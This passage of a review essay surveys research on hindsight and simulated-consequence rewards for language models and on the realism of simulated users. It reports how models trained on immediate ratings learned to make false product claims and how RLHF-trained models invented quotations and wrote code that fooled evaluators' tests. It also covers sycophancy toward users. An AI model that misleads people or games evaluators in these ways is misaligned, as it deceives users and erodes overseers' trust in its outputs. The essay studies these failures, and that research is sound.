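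The pattern was the same with Llama-3-8B for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight ratings raised true utility. These two settings broaden the evidence less than they seem to, because they copy the structure of the shopping task, with features such as fresh pasta for a restaurant or mentoring for a course. None of the three settings involves advice whose quality is a matter of judgment.

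### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Both were trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each person received a shopping task with one required feature and could ask the assistant about that feature, ask about prices, or decide whether to buy. After buying something or leaving, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

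| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterward | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share of buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

Judging by the averages and standard deviations for true utility, about half the people who used the first assistant bought an unsuitable product, compared with between 6% and 15% of those who used the second, even though the two groups were about equally satisfied when they made their decision. People who gave the second assistant higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between ratings and purchases for the first.

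The nearly equal immediate ratings also complicate the explanation that assistants learn to mislead because false claims earn higher ratings. People in this study rated the misleading assistant only 0.05 points higher, a difference well within what chance would produce. The preference for misleading answers in training came from Llama-3.1-70B playing a customer, and the study doesn't show that real customers' ratings would have favored those answers as strongly. They might have if each person had compared two shops, as the simulated judge did.

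The study used only ten scenarios, with ten people per assistant in each. Liang and colleagues generated the assistants' replies in advance, and participants chose from a fixed set of questions. People in the same scenario who asked the same question of the same assistant would therefore have read the same reply, so the study is closer to a test of ten conversations per assistant than of 100. The published significance tests treat every participant as independent and so overstate the certainty of the results. However, Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across scenarios. If that means all ten, two equally good assistants would produce such a result only about once in 1,000 studies.

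Scripted replies also prevented participants from challenging a claim, asking for proof or rephrasing a question. In an open conversation, a cautious shopper might have uncovered some of the false claims, but a persuasive assistant might have had more chances to mislead.

### How honest was the original model?

The human study did not test Llama-3-8B as it was before either kind of training, so its results could mean that hindsight ratings made the assistant more honest, that immediate ratings made it less honest, or both. In the simulations, true utility rose during training on hindsight ratings, which suggests some real improvement. A later paper from the same group measured how much harm the immediate ratings had done.

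*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the models trained on immediate ratings with the originals. Each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios had three versions, in which the specifications confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, ruled it out or left it open. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the specifications said | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
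|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The original model was already unreliable, but training on immediate ratings made its answers much less informative. If the three situations are equally common, the specifications support the original model's "yes" 73% of the time. After training, they support it only 39% of the time, barely more than the one-third a customer could assume without asking.

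Liang and colleagues also gave the trained model multiple-choice questions about the products' features and used the probabilities it assigned to the answers to estimate what it took to be true. These estimates deteriorated less than its statements to customers did. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than less able to recognize it.

Training on immediate ratings may therefore have caused much of the gap between the two assistants in the human study, by doing damage that the hindsight-trained assistant avoided. *Machine Bullshit* didn't test hindsight-trained models, so there are no matching figures for them. In one published conversation, a customer wants a television that can play 3D films. Two of the three sets can, but the description of the cheapest doesn't mention 3D. The assistant trained on immediate ratings says all three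 can play them. The hindsight-trained assistant says the cheapest set's 3D capability is "not specified" and recommends the cheaper of the other two.

### Does training on human ratings teach models to mislead people?

The judge in the RLHS experiments was a language model, and the shop was set up so that customers couldn't check what they were told. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for the same problem with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct.

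For the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues used PPO with three different rewards. The reading task had two, each from a reward model. One model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The programming reward was based on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how evaluators checked programs.

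| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models were correct hardly more often. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations or with more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

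When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This fits the case for hindsight ratings, but Wen and colleagues didn't test ratings that people gave after learning the outcome.

Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the model received only about 482 tokens of each story during training. When they checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check whether the answer was right. In their rerun of the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

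They then repeated the reading experiment with general preferences as the reward. This time they gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. The model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't support this. When they kept the newer model and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The change of model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and not the part with human evaluators. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third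 of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues defend their setup as realistic in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that shortening text is common in popular training software and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source. But their 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and presented the result as what standard training produces.

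The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but it is unclear how strong that incentive is when raters have reasonable access to the facts. The RLHS experiments don't settle this either, because the customer who gave the immediate rating could never see the specifications. Hindsight ratings may help much less when a careful rater could have spotted the error at once.

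### Effects beyond the shop

An assistant that learns to be honest in shopping conversations might still make things up elsewhere. Liang and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B trained only on shopping conversations on three benchmarks unrelated to shopping. In TruthfulQA, a model chooses between a true answer and a false one that often reflects a popular misconception. The hindsight-trained model was more accurate on this benchmark than the one trained on immediate ratings. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains hallucinations, and TrustLLM covers several aspects of trustworthiness. Higher is better for every score in the table.

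| Test | Original model | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval: dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval: summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM: avoiding hallucination, average of four tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM: refusing to answer privacy-sensitive questions | 62% | 58% | 71% |

The hindsight-trained model did best in every row. The two trained models learned from the same kind of conversations, but the judge had different information for each, so the difference of 5 to 13 percentage points between them probably comes from the ratings.

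On HaluEval, the gains over the original model were only 1 to 4 points, and all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. HaluEval also tests whether a model recognizes hallucinations in other texts, not whether it produces them. On TrustLLM, most of the improvement in hallucination came from question answering, where the score rose from 41% to 52%, and summaries, where it rose from 42% to 51%. Scores on dialogue and multiple-choice questions rose by only one or two points.

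The improvement on privacy is harder to explain. The questions ask for email addresses from a collection of messages sent at the company Enron, a task that has little to do with shopping. An assistant that has learned to admit when a product description lacks the answer may also become more willing to decline other questions, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this. If this is the reason, the model may also decline some questions it could safely answer.

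### Simulating the wider consequences of advice

The customer in RLHS bears all the consequences of a purchase, but advice can also harm people outside the conversation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated such effects in *Beyond Reactive Safety* and used them to improve a model's answers.

The method starts with a request and the model's first answer. A second language model, the world model, lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and timescale (days, months or years). The method selects the most likely and severe events and identifies groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The world model then describes each group's likely concerns, and the first model uses these descriptions to revise its answer.

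Sun and colleagues based one example on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, leaving out names and dates so that the model wouldn't recall it. An engineering manager asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine to pass. The model's first answer explains how to build it. The simulated events include an official investigation and public outrage, and the revised answer strongly advises against the plan. But the world model, GPT-4o-mini, was trained long after the scandal and may have recognized it anyway, so the example is weak evidence of its ability to foresee something new.

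In the main comparison, a 13-billion-parameter "uncensored" version of Vicuna, an open model, generated the answers, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better. The table shows how often the revised answers beat those from three other methods on 100 requests from each of three safety tests.

| Compared with | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 83% | 61% |
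| Choosing the best of several answers | 95% | 77% | 52% |
| Debate between several models | 92% | 76% | 54% |

The largest gains came on AdvBench, which consists of short, openly harmful requests. A model can recognize these as dangerous without simulating years of social change. The method did worst on WildGuardMix, where some harmful requests are hidden inside long stories, and it lost 25% to 31% of comparisons there. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and simulated the events, the win rate against debate was 99% on AdvBench but only 61% and 50% on the other two datasets.

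Sun and colleagues also wrote a more relevant test with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has 100 requests, in areas such as education, work and relationships, that seem harmless but could lead to harm once someone acts on the answer. Simulating events improved the model's ability to identify the harmful ones by more than 20%. However, annotators checked the requests using consequences a language model had proposed, which may favor a method that looks for harm in the same way.

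The researchers also trained the model with DPO on 12,000 prompts to prefer the revised answers to the originals, which avoids running the simulation for every answer. The trained model still won more often than it lost against models trained on other kinds of feedback, though ties became more common.

Unlike the world model in RLHS, this one receives the answer whose consequences it simulates, so a misleading answer could also distort the simulation. The simulations also contained errors, and 72% of those that Sun and colleagues classified were causal errors, where one event did not plausibly lead to the next. Good feedback didn't always help. When a user planning to rob a shop asked how long a cousin should wait in the car, the simulation identified the people who would be harmed. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

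These experiments tested whether answers were safe, not whether they were true or free of flattery. They make it more plausible that simulated consequences can improve advice outside a shop, but don't show that the simulations were accurate.

### Sycophancy

Liang and colleagues measured sycophancy with a part of TrustLLM that tests how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. A lower score is better. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight-trained version 0.667. Hindsight training therefore lowered the original model's score by less than 3%. Liang and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

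A small effect is unsurprising, because the assistant in the shop never had to disagree with anyone. The customer has a requirement but no opinion about which products meet it. A false "yes" may please the customer, but it differs from abandoning a correct answer because the user objects, or praising a bad plan because the user is proud of it. *Machine Bullshit* similarly lists sycophancy separately from unsupported claims and from *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

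Sycophancy can also build up over a conversation as a user repeats an opinion or becomes annoyed, which a single-question test can't reveal. *SPINE* (2026) tests for this by putting models under pressure for up to 25 turns and adapting the pressure to their replies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, an earlier test of 17 models. In that test, alignment training made multi-turn sycophancy worse, while larger models and models that reason before answering resisted it better.

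No published study appears to have trained an assistant on hindsight ratings or another future-aware reward and then given it such a test. In August 2026, *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, was still calling on developers to reward later outcomes such as reduced regret instead of momentary approval. It proposes offering this at first as a mode users can choose.

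The experiment closest to hindsight rating asked people to predict the long-term benefit of advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a model that first learned to imitate reference answers to requests for personal advice and then trained with GRPO on a score for the quality of its advice. On posts that included people asking whether they had been in the wrong in a dispute, the training reduced emotional validation from 4.36 to 3.57 on a five-point scale and acceptance of the user's account of the situation from 4.68 to 3.92.

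Experienced raters then compared the trained model's advice with that of a standard assistant. When they said which they preferred at that moment, the trained model had a 49.5% chance of ranking higher, so neither had a clear advantage. When they judged which would help more in the longer term, its chance rose to 56.3%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4. People can therefore sometimes recognize that less agreeable advice would serve them better, even without seeing any consequences. A developer could use this by asking raters about longer-term benefit, which would take far fewer resources than simulating outcomes. But the raters were only predicting what would help, and the study didn't follow anyone who took the advice.

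Sycophancy can also be reduced without considering a reply's later consequences. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguish giving up a correct answer under social pressure from ignoring evidence in the conversation, two faults that a single reward tends to mix up. They trained five models with a reward that had separate terms for resisting pressure, using the evidence, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing too readily and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell on every measure they used. Hindsight ratings would need an advantage over direct methods like this one to count as a good remedy for sycophancy.

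Simulated users also don't respond to flattery as people do, which makes it harder to train against sycophancy in simulated conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares turn-by-turn changes in sycophancy when models talk to real and simulated users. Real users became only slightly more agreeable, while simulated users were highly agreeable from their first response onward. Real users and models tended to make each other more sycophantic from one turn to the next. With simulated users, the model tended to become less sycophantic after the user became more so. An assistant trained on these simulations would therefore get little practice at stopping the escalation that occurs with real people.

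## How wrong can a score from simulated continuations be?

A reply's *simulation error* is the difference between its score from simulated consequences and the score it would get from real ones. It has five main sources, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | A few lucky or unlucky continuations decide the score | More continuations per reply |
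| Too short a window | The score leaves out everything after the last simulated turn | A longer window |
| A simulated user unlike real ones | The continuations contain reactions that people wouldn't have | A more realistic simulator |
| A faulty judge | A realistic continuation gets the wrong score | A better judge, or a test of the result |
| An assistant that changes during training | The continuations come from a different assistant than the one in training | New simulations with the current assistant |

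Small samples cause random errors, which largely cancel out over thousands of training pairs. The other four sources of error can bias scores in the same direction every time, and simulating more of the same conversations reduces the random error but not this bias.

### Too few samples

CollabLLM scores each reply on three continuations. The more scores vary across continuations of the same reply, the more often this method puts two replies in the wrong order. A standard deviation of 0.6 is a reasonable assumption for this variation, because task success alone contributes 0.5 when the assistant succeeds half the time. Wu and colleagues report spreads of 0.62 and 0.76 for chosen and rejected coding replies, but these measure variation between replies, so they also reflect differences in task difficulty.

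With n continuations of each reply, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of

0.6 × √(2/n)

For n = 3 this is 0.49. In the coding data, chosen replies averaged 0.494 and rejected ones 0.207, a gap of 0.29. If the true gap between two replies is 0.29 and chance variation follows a bell curve, averaging three continuations per reply will rank the worse reply first about 28% of the time. The table also shows the error rate for a gap half as large, and the number of model calls needed to compare two replies with a window of two.

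| Continuations per reply | Wrong order, gap 0.29 | Wrong order, gap 0.145 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 43% | 12 |
| 3 | 28% | 38% | 32 |
| 12 | 12% | 28% | 122 |
| 24 | 5% | 20% | 242 |

Halving the gap means that a developer needs four times as many continuations for the same reliability.

The true gap is probably smaller than 0.29, because Wu and colleagues used the same noisy scores to choose the pairs and to measure the gap between them. A reply with three lucky continuations is more likely to become the chosen reply, and that luck inflates the measured gap. Suppose two replies are equally good and the scores of their continuations vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the reply that happens to score higher always becomes the chosen one, the average gap will be 0.39. With a standard deviation of 0.44, it will be 0.29, the published figure.

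Luck alone could therefore produce the published gap, although the trained models later improved, which suggests that some of the gap was real. The calculation also shows that a spread of 0.6 is too high for the average coding task, unless most of the variation comes from a minority of tasks. A developer could measure the true gap by choosing pairs with one set of continuations and rescoring them with a new set.

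### A simulated user unlike real ones

The error from an unrealistic simulated user has an upper limit, which depends on how much the simulator's behaviour differs from that of real users. The usual measure of this difference is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If 70% of real users answer a clarifying question and the rest ignore it, while the simulator answers 80% of the time, the distance is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0, when the two behave identically, to 1, when they have no behaviour in common.

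Let e be the largest distance at any turn, given the same history. Now imagine a real and a simulated conversation that start from the same reply and run side by side. A standard result in probability theory says that they can be paired so that both users send the same message with a probability of at least 1 − e. As long as the messages match, the assistant has the same history in both conversations and can give the same answer. The chance that the conversations separate is at most e at each turn, and so at most w × e over a window of w turns. If they never separate, they get the same score. If they do, the scores can't differ by more than the range of the scoring scale. On average, therefore,

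error from the simulator ≤ w × e × range

CollabLLM's score runs from −1 to 2, a range of 3. With a window of two and e = 0.1, a score can be off by up to 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, about twice the gap of 0.29 between the two replies' scores. The two scores can be off in opposite directions, so the gap can be off by up to 1.2. To guarantee the correct order, e would have to be below about 0.024.

These limits are worst cases. An error that raises both scores equally doesn't change the ranking, and many differences in how users behave hardly affect the result. In the RLHS shop, for example, a small world model worked almost as well as a large one. But an ordinary mistake can come close to the limit. In the earlier tokenizing example, asking a question was worth 0.9 if every user answered and 0.72 if one in five left instead. If one in five does leave, a simulator that always answers would score asking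 0.18 too high. For one turn, with e = 0.2 and a range of 1, the limit is 0.2. This error also reverses the ranking, because guessing was worth 0.8.

The formula is hard to apply to exact wording. People phrase the same request in many ways, so even a realistic simulator will rarely send the same message as a real user. A developer can instead compare kinds of message, such as answers, corrections and new requests, but then the limit holds only if differences in wording don't affect the assistant or the score.

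Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, but theirs grows faster with the length of the conversation. In their theorem the assistant earns a reward at every turn, so an unrealistic early message can affect every later reward. If the simulator is equally inaccurate at each of H turns, the limit is proportional to H(H + 1)/2, which is 3 for two turns and 10 for four. They conclude that simulator error builds up quadratically. CollabLLM gives each continuation a single score, so its limit only doubles when the window doubles. The same is true of the training method that Wang and colleagues propose, because it also gives one reward at the end.

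### Too short a window

CollabLLM's training conversations average about five turns, so a window of two turns often ends before the work is finished. This disadvantages replies whose benefit comes late. If an assistant needs to ask three questions before it can write a good personal statement, the window for the first question ends after the third, before there is a document to score.

A longer window leaves out less but contains more simulated messages. Both effects fit into one limit:

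total error ≤ range × (share of real conversations still unfinished after w turns + w × e)

Suppose that half of the remaining conversations end with each additional turn, e is 0.1 and the range is 3.

| Window | Limit on error from cutting off | Limit on error from the simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
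| 4 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1.50 | 1.59 |

A window of three turns gives the lowest limit on the error here. The best window is one turn with a worse simulator (e = 0.3) and five turns with a much better one (e = 0.02). Actual errors would usually be smaller than these limits, but the best window still depends on how realistic the simulator is.

Wu and colleagues used the same simulator to play the user in training and testing. Their comparison of windows could therefore show the benefit of looking further ahead, but not the harm from relying on an unrealistic simulated user.

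The same trade-off exists wherever reinforcement learning uses a simulated environment. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, recommend starting from situations in real data and simulating only a short way ahead. This approach learned from less data than earlier methods of its kind and worked on long tasks where some of them failed entirely. CollabLLM also simulates only a short way ahead, but the conversation history it starts from is usually simulated too. The formulas above take that history as given, so they leave out any errors already in it.

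### A changing assistant and a faulty judge

The argument about simulated users also applies to the assistant. If the assistant in the simulation differs from the one in training by a distance of at most a at each turn, the limit increases by w × a × range. In CollabLLM's ready-made data, where GPT-4o plays the assistant, a may be large, but switching to the current model improved task results by a point or less. This source of error is also the easiest to deal with, because the developer has the current assistant and can rerun the simulation with it.

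Stored conversations can also leave gaps in what an assistant learns. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor whose student points out a small mistake it made. If the stored conversations contain only correct explanations, the tutor has not practised recovering from its own errors.

A faulty judge can make the score wrong even when the users and the assistant are realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings with people's on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In each task, an AI agent talks to a customer, follows the company's rules and changes bookings or orders in a database. For the study, 451 people in the United States played the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and rated the agent afterward. GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations.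 Its overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

If a judge overrates every reply by the same amount, the ranking of the replies doesn't change. But GPT-5.1 overrated some qualities much more than others, so a reward that combines several such ratings would give too much credit for those qualities.

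Scores may still be wrong when a program replaces the judge. τ-bench automatically checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. It isn't clear whether to trust the check or the participants. τ-bench has known errors in its tasks and checks, but the participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, when some may not have realized that the agent had changed the wrong booking.

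### Simulated and real customers

Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers. With most of the general-purpose models it succeeded more often, and the highest rate was 77.8%.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier than people did. GPT-4o, playing the customer, sent messages of three words or fewer only 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of theirs. In one task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when asked, which took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.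 When an agent looked up the wrong flight, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested an alternative.

These habits could distort a future-aware reward. A two-turn window covers most of a three-turn conversation but only a quarter of an eight-turn one, so it may seem long enough in simulation but be too short for real conversations. Clarifying questions are also likely to score too high with a cooperative simulator, because they help only if the user answers them.

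The difference of up to 14 points may be an underestimate. The participants were acting a role and had no real flight to change. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the part properly, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people. The comparison doesn't show which of the simulators' habits raised the success rate.

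Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, the best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user in CollabLLM, scored 72.1. CollabLLM tells its simulated users to be vague and careless, which may make them more realistic than the simulated customers in this test, but such instructions don't always help. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated at errors, its index over 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people.

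Simulation can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success rate, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the scores either. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

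Part of this pattern is a statistical effect like the one that inflates CollabLLM's gap. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs. If all five runs of a task failed, that may have been partly bad luck, and the success rate would probably be higher in any new test, even with the same simulator. There were also only three tasks at each difficulty level.

The simulation was less accurate for some groups, so a reward from it would reflect their results much less accurately. Among American participants, the average difference between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average difference was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard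 American English and 18.9 for Indian participants.

### Search, coding, writing and planning

Customer-service tasks give the customer detailed instructions, which limits variation. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied conversational search, where people ask a series of questions and the system looks for passages that answer them. A language model playing the searcher wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the human-written messages. Those messages came from the organizers of a search benchmark, so they only approximate what ordinary searchers type.

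Simulated queries found relevant passages where real ones did not. On a difficult set of 116 queries, the real ones scored 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top five results, and the simulated ones scored 0.136 higher. Telling the simulator to keep messages short fixed their length, but the simulated queries still scored 0.087 higher than the real ones. The real query found nothing relevant in 86% of cases, and in 57% of those the simulated query found something relevant. On an easier set there was no clear difference, so the simulator was most misleading where real users had the most trouble.

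In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing, two of the tasks that CollabLLM trains on. They took 5,000 conversations of each kind from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model extract each user's goal. Every simulator then pursued the same goals with a different assistant, Qwen3.5-122B. A language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave feedback and supplied background. A program sorted similar descriptions into 500 groups, and Mehri and colleagues compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

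The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions for some of the simulators. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they overlap less.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned simulator) | 0.35 | 0.41 |
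| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users many times more than a second group of real users did. Total variation distance is never smaller than the divergence used to measure this gap, so for writing it is at least 0.41 over a whole conversation, which is far too large for a reliable guarantee. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated behaviour 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposals when it played a programmer, but it rarely imitated terse, commanding users and too often greeted, thanked and praised the assistant.

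Some of the gap may arise because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen. Comparing the simulators with one another is fairer, because they all talked to Qwen. Many of them resemble one another, so agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either is realistic. Mixing dissimilar simulators sometimes helped. For coding, choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226.

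People also tend to divide up a task differently from simulated users. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or learning a skill with an assistant, and simulated 1,856 more. The simulated users were more likely than people to ask for a complete plan at the start instead of working step by step, except when choosing gifts. An assistant in such a simulation has fewer chances to show whether it copes well with requirements that emerge gradually.

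### What training on real messages improves

Role-playing simulators may be unrealistic because their developers trained them to be good assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a simulator, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of the conversation. They took 343,951 conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarize each user's goal in general terms. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and no assistant training to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far, and to output a marker when the real user had stopped writing.

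Naous and colleagues compared it with role-playing simulators, including GPT-4o-mini. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 66 | 95 | 94 |
| How human the messages look to an AI-text detector | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 15 | 64 | – |
| Staying in the role of the user | 80 | 94 | – |
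| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests something else | 89 | 95 | – |

In the role test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, answered in a fifth of cases, as a helpful assistant would. GPT-4o did so in more than 60%, so the stronger assistant was the worse user in this test. Naous and colleagues found similar reversals in some other tests. But stronger assistants aren't always worse users, since Mehri and colleagues later compared simulators and found GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most realistic.

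UserLM-8b also made tasks harder. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming problems, ten times each. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. They think the lower score is closer to what real users would experience, but no people attempted the same problems. UserLM-8b gave only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the role-playing simulators. It also added many demands of its own, such as a different name for the function. These omissions and additions can cause wrong answers, so they may account for some of the 17-point drop.

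The tests with τ-bench support this doubt. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four fine-tuned simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested than it did with people. UserLM-8b, which scored only 62.0 on their index, below GPT-4o-mini, put nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes in each message as people did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, however, UserLM-8b wrote more like real users than any of the other 23 simulators did, although it had been trained on the same collection that supplied the test conversations. Fine-tuning on real messages seems to teach a model how people write and when they leave a conversation, but makes it less reliable at pursuing a detailed goal. CollabLLM needs a simulator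 that can do both, because it scores the result against a particular article or function.

A lower success rate can also mean that a simulator has become less compliant. *DIAL* (2025) describes a simulator trained to fool a model that classifies users as simulated or real. On a set of booking tasks, this simulator produced a lower success rate than one trained only to imitate real users. The test counted a task as successful if the simulated user was satisfied, without checking the assistant's answers against the database, so an overly agreeable simulator would have raised the success rate.

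Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, train UserLM-2.0 with a similar contest and add a reward for staying on task. They start with a simulator that imitates real users and improve it with reinforcement learning. An LLM judge checks how many details of the goal the simulated user communicates, and a smaller model, the discriminator, estimates whether the messages came from a real person. They retrain the discriminator every 25 training steps on the simulator's latest messages. When they left it unchanged, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns.

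They then counted how many simulated conversations were valid. A valid conversation had to end properly, avoid basic errors such as switching roles, communicate at least 80% of the goal, and look real to at least one of three detectors. Only 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6-Sol followed its goals well, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed the detectors.

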